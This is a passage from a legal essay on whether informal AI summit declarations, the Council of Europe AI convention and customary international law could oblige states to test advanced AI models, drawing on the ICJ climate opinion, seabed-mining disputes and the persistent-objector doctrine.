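But Thailand, as Siam, was already a party to the 1904 treaty rather than an outsider to it. The treaty required the two sides to fix a border, and the dispute was about which border they had fixed. The judges held that once both governments had accepted the map, it became part of the treaty settlement. The Court therefore used Thailand's conduct to interpret an existing commitment, whereas Denmark and the Netherlands wanted it to infer a commitment from West Germany's conduct.

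The two governments also differed in what they knew. Siam had a map that showed the temple on the other side of the boundary line. West Germany had only the general method in Article 6, and it protested promptly once its neighbours applied that method and the effect became clear. Thailand kept quiet about the map, and its ministers also asked for extra copies and its officials went on using it.

The two judgments are not fully consistent on reliance. In 1969 the Court required proof of detriment, but in 1962 it had accepted that France and Cambodia relied on Thailand without identifying what they lost by doing so. That omission did not affect the 1962 result, because the judges had already found that Siam accepted the map. The stricter 1969 test is the safer guide today, since the Court again required proof of detriment or advantage in Bolivia's case.

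Borders are also unusual because, as the International Court of Justice stressed, states fix them to achieve stability and finality, which they could not do if either side could reopen the line whenever it found a mistake. Methods of testing AI models need to change as the models do, so there is less reason to hold a government permanently to a method it failed to question. The *Temple* ruling is therefore a weaker precedent for AI than its broad language about silence suggests.

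### Three years of silence about AI testing

Suppose that A, B and several allies have had their national institutes test advanced AI models before release for the past three years. Their rival C has read their public reports and has never commented. A now says that C must test its own models too. A lawyer advising C could work through these questions in order:

1. Has C accepted the duty expressly, in a treaty or another binding form? If so, its silence is irrelevant.
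2. Did the group claim that C had the duty, or otherwise do something that called for C's objection?
3. Did C know of this, or have clear notice of it, and was it able to respond?
4. Did C stay silent for longer than it reasonably needed to reply? If the answers to questions 2, 3 and 4 are all yes, C may have acquiesced.
5. Did C clearly represent that it accepted the duty, and did another state rely on this to its own detriment or to C's advantage? If so, estoppel may apply.
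6. Has testing become a customary duty, through general and nearly uniform practice that states follow because they believe the law requires it?

C is not bound. It has not expressly accepted anything, and the argument from acquiescence fails at question 2. The group tested its own models and asked nothing of C, so C had no reason to object, however long the practice lasted. Estoppel fails because C made no representation. The argument from custom fails because testing by several allied governments is not a general practice, and those governments may well describe their testing as voluntary. C's silence is not evidence of *opinio juris*, because nothing called for a reaction.

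The answer could change if, three years ago, A had sent C a diplomatic note that asserted C was legally obliged to test every model it exports and enclosed the group's test procedures. Suppose C's technology minister thanked A and asked for more copies for regional regulators. C's exporters then got faster entry to A's market, and A closed its own inspection office because it expected C to do the testing. A would have a serious argument for acquiescence and some basis for estoppel. Three years might well be long enough.

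## AI summit declarations and the governments that did not sign

Governments issued declarations at four AI summits between 2023 and 2026, but the leading AI powers did not always endorse the same ones. China endorsed the first declaration, at Bletchley Park in England, but neither of the government statements from Seoul. It also endorsed the Paris declaration, which the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign. All three countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration of February 2026.

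These declarations are informal accords, so they do not bind even the governments that joined. A proposition from the declarations could still bind a government that did not join if governments had repeated it and acted on it until it became customary international law. The most likely candidate is the proposition that developers must test their most capable AI models for serious dangers.

### Who joined each declaration

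The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the European Union. New Zealand joined nearly a year later. On the summit's second day, the leaders of ten of the listed countries and the EU met several AI companies to discuss testing new models. China was not one of the ten. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records the outcome of the meeting.

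In May 2024 the same ten countries and the EU agreed to the Seoul Declaration, and the next day ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to a longer statement. Both texts are in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). China joined neither, and neither did Brazil or Ireland, which had both been at Bletchley. A government's absence from the lists does not by itself show that it objected to anything.

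The copy of the Paris statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission as signatories. The Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 87 countries, including Russia and Iran, as well as the EU and a UN agricultural fund. The total had reached 91 by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

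| Text | US | UK | China | Position on testing advanced models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Developers have a strong responsibility for safety, including through testing. |
| Leaders' session on testing, November 2023 | Yes | Yes | No | Governments and developers should work together on it. |
| Seoul Declaration and annex, May 2024 | Yes | Yes | No | Cooperation may include exchanging or jointly creating evaluations. |
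| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Yes | Yes | No | Governments have a growing role in promoting external evaluations. |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | No | No | Yes | None. |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | None. |

### What the participants undertook to do

Most sentences in these texts begin with a verb that records an opinion. At Bletchley the governments "affirm" that AI should be safe and that developers of the most advanced systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for their safety. They "encourage" developers to be open about their plans to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. The governments are stating what they think companies should do, but they don't promise to make companies do it.

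The governments used "resolve" for things they meant to do themselves, which were to intensify their cooperation, support an international research network on AI safety and keep a global dialogue going. These are political commitments, but almost any meeting between officials would fulfil them.

In Seoul, the ministers came closer to accepting a specific task. They recognised their "increasing role in promoting credible external evaluations" of models developed in their jurisdictions that could pose severe risks. With external evaluation, a company would no longer be the only judge of its own product. But the ministers did not promise to ensure that evaluations happen, or settle who would carry them out or what would follow from a bad result. They also planned to identify the thresholds at which risks become severe, and hoped to develop proposals before the Paris summit, but the Paris statement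 contains no thresholds. The ministers kept their strongest phrase, "we are committed", for subjects such as AI education and small businesses' access to AI resources, which hardly any government opposes.

The Paris signatories promised to "keep addressing" the risks that AI poses to the integrity of information. They praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits but said only that they "note" the voluntary commitments launched there. The UN General Assembly has formally declared that "notes" and "takes note of" express neither approval nor disapproval. If the Paris signatories used the word in the same way, China, as a signatory, acknowledged the Seoul commitments without adopting them.

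In the New Delhi declaration, the governments "take note" of a charter on access to AI resources as a "voluntary and non-binding framework", and they describe nearly all the summit's other initiatives as voluntary too. On security, they recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". The words "safe" and "safety" do not appear in the declaration.

The largest group of participants therefore agreed to the weakest wording on safety. A plausible reason, given in *Shaping the Future of AI* (2025) from the British research programme K4DD, is that non-binding instruments attract participants more easily because they have no built-in consequences for non-compliance.

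### Why the United States and the United Kingdom refused the Paris statement

The British government said it agreed with much of the Paris text but did not sign it. In a letter to another member of the House of Lords, the minister Twycross (2025) wrote that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. The government did sign agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity in Paris. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it difficult to see what the government disagreed with in the statement.

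The Law Gazette reported that the United States declined to give its reasons for not signing. Computer Weekly quoted Vice-President JD Vance as telling the summit that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry". A year later, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, said Vance had tried to move the discussion "from safety to opportunity" (Kratsios 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*).

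The Law Gazette thought Britain and the United States had refused to sign for opposite reasons, and this seems right. Britain said the text was too thin, while the United States probably disliked its references to international governance. Britain's refusal, at least, should not be read as opposition to AI safety.

The refusals by the United Kingdom and the United States to sign the Paris statement had almost no legal effect, because the statement placed no legal duties on its signatories. Neither country withdrew from the Bletchley or Seoul texts. A government can leave an informal accord at any time, but declining to sign a later text with different contents does not amount to leaving. The main legal effect is that nobody can use the Paris statement as evidence of what either government believes the law to be.

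The political damage was easier to see for Britain, which had hosted the first summit. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact argued in *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025) that the refusal damaged the country's standing. It also described the statement as "committing" signatories to an open, inclusive and ethical approach, which is too strong, since they had only affirmed these aims as priorities. DW (2025) called Britain and the United States notable absentees. The United States probably minded this less, because Vance had gone to Paris to argue for a different approach.

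### What the New Delhi signatures concede

On 20 February 2026 Kratsios told the New Delhi summit that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). The United States supported the summit's declaration, which came out late the next day (Fortune, 2026). Brookings, an American think tank, considered this noteworthy because the United States had refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration.

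The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) presented the rejection of global governance as a main theme of Kratsios's speech. That position is largely consistent with signing the declaration, which refers to respect for national sovereignty and relies on voluntary initiatives. A government can therefore endorse the declaration and still oppose any world regulator.

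The United States did not accept the Paris statement by signing the New Delhi declaration. The New Delhi text does not mention Paris, and the United States has conceded nothing on subjects that appear only in the Paris text, such as market concentration and a UN dialogue about AI governance. Other governments can cite its signature as support for what the New Delhi text does say, including the need for "further international cooperation". The two declarations also share aims on energy use and wider access to AI, so the United States would find it awkward to object to those aims in principle.

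Britain signed the New Delhi declaration in 2026, although it is no clearer than the Paris statement about global governance and does not mention national security. If these had been the only obstacles to signing in 2025, Britain should have had trouble signing in 2026 too. The government may have decided that a less substantial text was harmless, or it may have wanted to stay aligned with the United States both times. Neither motive would change the legal effect of its signature.

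### Whether a duty to test advanced models is becoming custom

Suppose A accuses C of breaking this rule: "States must ensure that developers test their most capable models for severe dangers before release." A would need to show that the rule meets the *North Sea* conditions for customary international law, which concern the provision itself, participation, practice and *opinio juris*.

The first difficulty is that A's rule is more precise than anything in the summit texts. The Bletchley governments placed the responsibility on developers and listed testing alongside "other appropriate measures". No summit text specifies which models a developer must test, what the tests must cover or what counts as failure.

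The science does not yet fill these gaps. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) describe the evaluation of AI models as immature in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. Changing the prompts can significantly alter a model's results, and Britain's AI Security Institute has said that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. A legal rule can leave methods open, as a duty to take reasonable care does, but this rule is so loose that C could point to almost any test and claim to have complied.

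All four summits produced texts calling for "trustworthy" AI, so that call has been repeated more consistently. But it is even less suitable as a legal rule, because a court could hardly decide when a state had broken it.

Participation in the summits is less impressive than it looks, because different governments joined different texts. Agreement between rivals should count for more than agreement between allies, since rivals have a reason to reject anything that might slow them down, but it is evidence only of what they agreed to. Bletchley is the only summit text on testing that both the United States and China endorsed, and it assigns responsibility to developers. China was not at the leaders' session on testing the next day and did not endorse what the ministers at Seoul said about external evaluations. The next summit declaration that both countries endorsed did not mention testing.

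Government practice is growing but is still far from virtually uniform. The EU's AI Act requires evaluations of general-purpose models with systemic risk. Scholefield and colleagues give the threshold as 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations in training. President Biden's 2023 order required American developers to report on models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. China requires security assessments before the launch of some public AI services, largely to control their output. In her letter of July 2025, Twycross offered only an "ambition" to introduce AI legislation in Britain. Several governments also have institutes that test models, often by agreement with the companies.

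*Opinio juris* is the weakest part of A's case. When governments choose words that avoid obligation, that is good evidence for a court that they did not believe they were stating the law. The EU's own files on the Paris statement support this conclusion. In November 2024 the European Commission told the member states that the summit's statements would be a "non-binding instrument", according to the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025). The member states authorised negotiations two weeks later. All their delegations then voted to endorse the final text, which the Council's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) also labels as non-binding.

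Such wording does not prevent custom from forming later, but A would need evidence from outside the declarations that states' beliefs had changed. For example, a government might protest that the release of an untested model broke international law, or defend its own testing statute as a duty owed to other states.

If a custom began to form, the United States might cite Kratsios's speech to claim that it was a persistent objector. The claim would be weak, because a persistent objector has to oppose the rule itself, and Kratsios rejected global governance, which he associated with bureaucracy and centralised control. According to Brookings, he also said in New Delhi that regulatory and non-regulatory frameworks were a "necessity".

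### Whether repeated soft texts can harden into law

Some lawyers would argue that customary international law often begins with texts like the summit declarations. In 1963, for example, the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted a declaration of legal principles for outer space. The United States and the Soviet Union both said they would respect it, and most of its contents went into a treaty four years later. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice accepted that General Assembly resolutions can be evidence of *opinio juris*, the belief that a practice is legally required, and that a series of them may show this belief developing gradually.

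In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted by consensus an American proposal on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. That resolution encourages governments to promote testing AI systems for risks before deployment. Two months later the Seoul leaders welcomed it and said it had "solidified the global understanding" that AI systems need safeguards. In July 2024 the Assembly adopted, also by consensus, a Chinese proposal on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. In August 2025 it set up the scientific panel and the global dialogue that the Paris signatories had supported.

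Other bodies have produced similar texts. In 2021, all 193 countries then in UNESCO, the UN's educational and scientific organisation, adopted its recommendation on AI ethics (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, *What Does AI Success Look Like?*, 2026). The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, has AI principles that its 38 members and eight other countries support. Together with the European and American thresholds, these texts could suggest that a rule is emerging, with support from both rivals and with legislation in two of the largest markets.

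The argument is right about how custom can form, but the evidence does not yet support it for AI. The 1963 declaration set out legal principles, and the rivals treated them as such. The 2024 resolution does not cover military AI and mostly encourages governments to act, so letting it pass by consensus is little evidence that a government accepted a legal obligation. In its 2018 conclusions on custom, the International Law Commission also stated that a resolution cannot create a customary rule by itself.

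National laws do not show that governments believe international law requires them to regulate AI. A testing statute proves that a government thinks its companies should test their models, and perhaps that its voters want them to, but not that the government thinks other countries could sue it for repealing the statute. Trump's revocation of Biden's order shows how easily a government can reverse such a policy.

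A series of texts is also more persuasive when later texts strengthen earlier ones. At Bletchley, governments emphasised developers' responsibility for testing. In Seoul they moved to external evaluations, and in Paris and New Delhi they dropped the subject. Those who argue that the declarations are hardening into law could reasonably reply that summit themes change with each host, and that omitting testing is not the same as repudiating it. But their case requires a growing conviction among states that they are legally bound, and a change of theme is not evidence of that.

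If a state already has a duty to prevent harm to its neighbours, a court might consult the declarations to decide what reasonable care involves.

### The Council of Europe's treaty on AI

Governments can create legal duties on AI when they want to. In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature. Under the convention, each party "shall" adopt or maintain measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Where appropriate, these measures must require testing before a system is first used. The parties can still choose how to deal with risks from private companies, and they need not apply the convention to activities that protect national security.

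By March 2026, the EU and 18 countries, including Britain, Canada and Japan, had signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, but none had ratified it, according to Golpayegani and colleagues. The United States had signed under Biden. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, to enter into force. Golpayegani and colleagues call it non-binding for this reason. Its main duties did not yet apply, but signatories did have an interim duty under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which does not oblige them to start testing AI systems.

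Britain signed this treaty in September 2024 but declined to sign the Paris declaration five months later. A government can evidently be willing to accept binding rules and still reject a political text whose contents it dislikes.

China has not signed the convention and, as a non-party, would have no obligations under it even after it entered into force. China could join only if the Council of Europe invited it with the agreement of all existing parties.

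## Climate and the deep seabed: rules said to bind states outside the treaty

China has no duties under the Council of Europe's AI convention because it has not joined, but customary international law could give it similar duties. Governments have recently argued about this kind of duty over climate change and seabed mining. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that states outside the climate treaties still have customary duties to prevent serious environmental harm and to cooperate. Since April 2025 the United States has been preparing to license mining on the international seabed under its own law, while the organisation that controls such mining under a treaty insists that the treaty's rules bind everyone. Some lawyers now argue that states must already regulate catastrophic AI risk, whatever accords they have joined.

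### Climate duties that apply without a treaty

In 2023 the UN General Assembly asked the Court what international law requires states to do about greenhouse gas emissions, and the judges answered unanimously on 23 July 2025. An advisory opinion is not binding, but governments and courts usually treat it as an authoritative account of the law.

The International Court of Justice found that states have customary duties to prevent significant harm to the environment and to cooperate in protecting it, in addition to any duties under the three climate treaties (the 1992 UN Framework Convention, the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement). Some states had argued that the treaties were a carefully balanced compromise and left no room for other rules. The Court disagreed, finding no conflict between the treaties and general international law, and no sign that the parties had meant the treaties to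 replace it.

The duty of prevention goes back to a 1941 arbitration over fumes that drifted from a Canadian smelter into the United States, and to the *Corfu Channel* case. Some governments said the duty covered only direct harm from one country to another. The Court held that it also covers the climate, even though many countries' emissions cause the damage and any one state's share may be hard to identify.

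This duty requires a state to act with due diligence by using the means reasonably available to it, including regulating private companies and enforcing the rules. A state can fulfil the duty even if harm occurs. Richer states must do more than poorer ones. The judges called the standard "stringent" for climate change because the scientific evidence of danger is so strong.

The duty to cooperate requires a state to make good-faith efforts to find suitable forms of collective action, but not to conclude a treaty. The state also cannot present its contribution as purely voluntary and something nobody else may examine.

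### Paragraph 315 and the cooperative outsider

In paragraph 315, the Court said that a state that has not joined the treaties but cooperates with the parties in an equivalent way "may, in certain instances, be considered to fulfil its customary obligations". A non-party that does not cooperate in this way has "the full burden of demonstrating" that its policies and practices meet those obligations.

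Suppose state C has not joined the Paris Agreement but cuts its emissions, publishes its plans and helps poorer countries much as a diligent party would. A court could take this as evidence that C exercised due diligence. C would still have no duties under the Agreement. If it stopped publishing plans but closed its coal-fired power stations faster than planned, it would not breach the Agreement's requirement to submit a new plan every five years, though it would need other evidence that it was taking enough care.

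Denmark and the Netherlands had cited West Germany's conduct to argue that it had taken on a new duty. Under paragraph 315, the state already has the duty, and its conduct only helps to show whether it has fulfilled it.

Under this passage, the treaties still have considerable influence over outsiders. A non-party that follows its own approach has to justify its policies, and the parties' practice is the obvious standard for judging them. The judges did not define equivalent cooperation. They named finance, technology transfer and help building expertise as the main forms of cooperation under the Paris Agreement, so a rich outsider that cut its emissions but paid nothing to poorer countries might not count as cooperating equivalently.

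The Court said that a party's full compliance with the climate treaties suggests that it substantially meets its customary duties, but does not guarantee it. Leaving a treaty does not end those duties. Foster points out in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States* that customary climate law would continue to bind the United States after its withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect in January 2026.

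### Who may mine the international seabed

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, adopted in 1982, has 172 parties. Part XI declares that the seabed beyond national jurisdiction and its minerals are the "common heritage of mankind". Companies may mine there only under a contract with the International Seabed Authority, which the Convention created. The United States has never ratified the Convention.

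On 24 April 2025 President Trump ordered his officials to speed up seabed mining permits, including for international waters, under a 1980 American statute, the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act. Five days later the American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied for rights in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, an area of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico where metal-rich nodules lie on the seabed.

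In *Statement by Ms. Leticia Reis de Carvalho*, the Authority's secretary-general replied that no state may exploit these minerals on its own. She said it was "common understanding" that this prohibition binds all states, including those that have not ratified the Convention. She also pointed out that the parties may not amend the common-heritage principle and must not recognise rights to minerals that anyone acquires in breach of Part XI. The Authority's *Media FAQs* (2025) went further and claimed that the United States itself recognises the Convention, including its seabed rules, as customary law and has acted consistently with this view.

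American officials rejected this in statements to the Convention's parties in June, Nagy's *U.S. Statement on Agenda Item 13* (2025), and to the Authority's assembly in July. The July text, the United States' *U.S. Intervention on Agenda Item 8* (2025), makes three main arguments:

- The United States accepts the Convention's rules on traditional uses of the sea, such as navigation, as custom, but has never accepted Part XI. In 1982 it called the seabed regime "purely contractual in character", and in 1983 President Reagan described seabed mining as a freedom open to all nations.
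- The parties take part in the Authority's work because the treaty gives them rights and duties there, so their participation is no evidence of *opinio juris*.
- If Part XI were custom, non-parties would be entitled to take part in the Authority as members, which nobody has ever recognised.

The Authority was wrong about the American position. The United States has consistently treated navigation and mining differently, and a state can accept one part of a treaty as custom without accepting the rest. It is harder to say whether Part XI binds outsiders anyway. With 172 parties, the Convention has the very wide participation that the *North Sea* judgment mentioned, but the United States is a specially affected state and has not joined. The judgment also supports the American view that the parties' participation is weak evidence of custom.

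The argument about membership is weaker, because a ban on unilateral mining could become customary law even if the Authority's voting rules and fees could not. The United States already accepts part of the regime, since its 1980 statute disclaims sovereignty over the deep seabed. The disagreement is over whether its companies need the Authority's permission to mine.

The climate opinion helps the Authority less than it might seem to. The Court treated the parties' practice under the climate treaties as an expression of custom, but it had already identified a general duty of prevention and used the treaties to work out what that duty required. The Authority needs treaty practice to establish a new prohibition, which requires much stronger evidence.

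### The persistent-objector rule

Even if a ban on unilateral mining has become customary law, the United States could claim to be exempt as a persistent objector. Under the International Law Commission's 2018 conclusions on custom, a state qualifies only if it objected while the rule was forming, expressed the objection clearly, made it known to other states and maintained it persistently.

The strictest requirement is that a state object before the customary rule exists. A later change of government does not let it start objecting. The state need not repeat its objection at every meeting, but it should do so when silence would suggest that it had changed its mind, for instance at a conference that reaffirms the rule. If it drops the objection, the rule binds it.

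The best-known authority for the persistent-objector rule is the *Fisheries* case of 1951. Britain argued that a country could close off a bay with a straight line only if the line was no longer than ten miles. The ICJ found that this was not a general rule, and added that it would not have applied to Norway anyway, because Norway had always opposed attempts to apply it to its coast. The judges did not need the second point to decide the case, and some scholars doubt that the persistent-objector rule has much support in court decisions.

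The American record on the seabed is unusually good evidence of persistent objection. It includes the statements of 1982 and 1983, testimony to Congress in 2007, an official digest of legal practice in 2010, and exploration licences that the United States has renewed for decades under its own law. Opponents can point out that in 1970 the United States voted for a General Assembly declaration that called the seabed the common heritage of mankind, though it said in 1982 that its support for such resolutions was not acquiescence. They can add that in 1994 it signed, but never ratified, an agreement revising Part XI, and that it has attended the Authority's meetings for years as an observer. The United States says that it attends to protect its own interests and does not recognise anything by doing so.

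A persistent objector's exemption does not cover peremptory norms, the few rules, such as the ban on genocide, from which no state may depart. The common-heritage principle is not a peremptory norm merely because, as Reis de Carvalho points out, the parties may not amend it. A peremptory norm must be accepted by the international community as a whole, not only by the parties to one treaty. The objection also does not release other states from the rule or from their treaties, so it cannot oblige the parties to recognise an American mining licence.

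For AI, the effect of an objection would depend on who made it. If a small country without AI developers objected to an emerging duty to test models, the duty could still become customary law and bind every other state. If the United States and China both objected, the customary rule might not form at all. Either government could object easily, by stating regularly that it does not accept any legal duty to test.

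### American licensing by November 2026

In January 2026 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the American agency in charge, began letting companies apply for an exploration licence and a mining permit together. The Metals Company's subsidiary applied the next day for about 65,000 square kilometres, up from about 25,000, according to The Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026). Parts of this area are covered by contracts between the Authority and the company's subsidiaries in Nauru and Tonga.

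Alberts and Alegría report in *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* that at least seven companies have filed about a dozen applications since April 2025, but nobody has begun commercial seabed mining anywhere. NOAA has certified one exploration application by The Metals Company's subsidiary, meaning that it considers the company and its plans adequate but has not yet granted a licence. Two conservation groups sued over the certification on 30 September, claiming that the agency had withheld documents from the public, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026).

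NOAA expects to decide by mid-December whether to certify the combined application, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). Even then it would have to prepare an environmental impact statement, as PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026) notes. Erik Noble, a senior official, told an industry conference that the first commercial permit would come within 12 months, according to Van Dyke's *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months*.

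Other governments have objected to the American claim. Brazil, France and China criticised the July 2025 statement, Greenpeace (2025) reported. That month the Authority's council asked the secretary-general to obtain information from contractors that might be violating their contracts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Seabed Regulators to Question Mining Firms Seeking US Licenses* (2025). These reactions make it hard for the United States to argue later that the parties acquiesced in its licences.

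The parties can also put pressure on the company without settling whether Part XI binds the United States. The Metals Company says it may use existing processing plants overseas. If a plant is in a country that has joined the Convention, that country could refuse the nodules because it has a duty not to recognise the company's rights. An American licence is worth less if the company cannot process or sell what it mines. The company's subsidiaries could also lose their contracts with the Authority.

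### The argument for an existing duty to regulate AI

Three law professors in Hong Kong argue that states already have a legal duty to reduce the risk that AI will cause human extinction. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, published their argument in March 2025, before the climate opinion. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. Many AI researchers think that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. They disagree about how likely this is, but few put the probability at zero.
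2. Under the precautionary principle, a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing action when delay could have irreversible consequences. Extinction is as irreversible as any harm can be.
3. The precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, so it applies outside environmental policy and without a treaty on AI.
4. Human rights law requires states to protect life. Read together with precaution, this obliges them to regulate AI before the danger is certain.

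General principles are a source of international law separate from treaties and custom. Druzin and colleagues therefore do not have to prove that governments already regulate extinction risk out of a sense of legal duty. That would be very difficult because, as they point out, existing AI laws mostly deal with other risks, such as privacy and consumer safety.

The third and fourth steps are the most open to challenge. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate exactly what precaution requires in law. The right to life has a firmer basis, but its reach is uncertain. China has signed but not ratified the main UN treaty on civil and political rights. The United States has ratified it but has long maintained that its duties under the treaty do not extend to people abroad, who could be among the victims of an American AI system.

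The climate opinion offers another way to reach much the same result. Every state has a customary duty to prevent significant environmental harm, and *Corfu Channel* expressed a wider duty not to knowingly let one's territory be used against the rights of other states. If a state must take care that its factories do not poison its neighbours, it seems odd to let it ignore an AI laboratory that could cause far more damage. On this view, precaution helps determine how much care the duty of prevention requires, so it need not be an independent rule.

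This argument is more modest, and I think that helps it, but it extends the opinion well beyond its subject.

The judges were discussing the environment, and an AI agent could shut down a foreign power grid without harming the environment. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm are broader, but they cover only harm through physical consequences, so they would apply more clearly to an engineered pathogen than to stolen data or manipulated voters.

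### Precaution and uncertain harm

In its climate opinion, the ICJ listed the "precautionary approach or principle" among the guiding principles for interpreting other rules, and said that it helps determine the care that prevention requires. The court did not call precaution a customary rule. The opinion therefore supports using precaution within an existing duty but does not confirm the free-standing principle that Druzin and colleagues need.

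A duty to prevent harm can apply even when the harm is uncertain. The Court said that risk depends on probability and severity together, so a small chance of an enormous disaster can count. The Commission's 2001 articles expressly include a low probability of disastrous harm. The Court also agreed with an earlier tribunal that a state fails to show due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks", and it said that states must actively look for the scientific information they need. A government with major AI developers would therefore have a weak defence if it said that it had never asked them about the dangers.

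But a legal duty requires some evidence of a risk. If severity alone were enough, anyone could create a duty by imagining a terrible enough outcome. On climate change, the Court could rely on reports that governments and scientists broadly accept, and it described the risk as indisputably established. Researchers don't agree to the same extent about the risk of extinction from AI. The evidence is much stronger for smaller harms, such as intrusions into computer networks, which AI agents have already carried out. A court would probably find a duty to guard against those intrusions long before it found one to prevent extinction.

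Precaution also leaves governments a good deal of choice. The Court quoted the version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which refers to "cost-effective measures". A state could argue that testing and incident reporting are cost-effective but that a halt to AI development is not, since it would also delay medical and scientific benefits.

### What due diligence would require

Even a state that accepted a duty of prevention for AI would not know exactly what the duty requires. The climate opinion's elements of due diligence suggest some answers but leave many details open.

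| Element | In the climate opinion | Possible equivalent for AI | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws and enforcement | Rules for public and private operators, with monitoring | A regulator that can demand tests and inspect developers | Which models and companies the rules should cover |
| Risk assessment | Assessment of particularly significant projects | Tests for dangerous capabilities before release | What to test for, and what counts as failure |
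| Scientific information | A duty to seek it, with UN climate reports as the main source | Test results and incident reports | How a government obtains data that companies hold |
| Notification | Warning and consulting other states where necessary | Alerts about escaped systems or dangerous releases | Which incidents qualify, and how quickly to report them |
| Capability | More demanding duties for states with greater means | More care from states with leading developers | What to expect of states that only import AI |

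An informal accord could fill some of these gaps. The International Court of Justice said that the standards relevant to due diligence "may arise from binding and non-binding norms", including recommended technical practices. The duty would come from customary international law, and a court could use the accord to decide what a careful government does. The court could do this even if the accord said it was not legally binding, because the court would be enforcing the duty rather than the accord.

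Suppose A and B's declaration has grown to include forty governments. These governments test powerful AI agents before release and warn each other of serious incidents within 72 hours. C has never joined. An agent that company E built in C then shuts down part of A's power grid in winter, and several people die. C had no law on testing, and it waited two weeks before telling A what it knew.

A could not claim that C broke the declaration, which C never signed. But A could still try to hold C to its standard by arguing that C had to take reasonable care to prevent such harm, that earlier incidents had shown the danger, and that forty governments had found workable precautions that C ignored.

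C could answer that it had used different precautions that were just as good, such as strict limits on what E's agents could access. It could say that the forty governments were mostly A's allies, or that they had chosen tests that suited their own companies. It could also argue that no test would have found the fault, or that an earlier warning would not have saved anyone. A would need evidence to rebut these points, and C would not automatically bear the burden of proof that paragraph 315 places on outsiders. The Court based that burden on nearly universal treaties and an established duty, and a new AI accord has neither.

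An objection to the declaration would not help C much. It might show that C did not regard the 72-hour limit as law, but the duty to prevent harm is decades old, and C cannot become a persistent objector to it now. C would do better to object to extending that duty to AI, since that extension is still unsettled.

A could make little use of the existing summit texts, since even the Bletchley Declaration, which both the United States and China endorsed, sets no deadline or method. A technical standard that laboratories in several rival countries used would probably carry more weight in court than a grander declaration signed by those countries' leaders.

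An accord can also protect a careless government outside it. If the forty governments had allowed themselves 30 days to report an incident, C could cite their practice to defend its two-week delay. A court might still find that C should have acted faster, just as complying with the climate treaties does not guarantee compliance with customary law. But A would find it awkward to demand more from C than it had asked of its partners.

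## Missile exports and money laundering: informal groups and the states outside them

States outside an informal group sometimes follow its rules because the members control something those states want. China, Israel and India all promised to observe missile export guidelines they had no part in writing, and each had something to gain from the United States by doing so. More than a dozen governments changed their banking laws after a group they did not belong to named them on a public list. None of these outsiders became a member by complying, and it is doubtful that any took on a legal duty.

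### The missile regime and its adherents

The Missile Technology Control Regime began in April 1987 as a shared export policy of the G7 countries, which wanted to stop other states from building missiles to carry nuclear weapons. It now has 35 members. Its website describes it as an informal political understanding that imposes no legally binding obligations, even on members. The regime has no system for verifying compliance, and each government applies the guidelines through its own export licences.

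The guidelines are strictest about Category I items, mainly rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Members should nearly always refuse to export these, and should never export factories for making them. Category II covers parts, materials and less sensitive systems, which members can license case by case. In 1992 the members extended the regime to cover missiles for delivering chemical and biological weapons.

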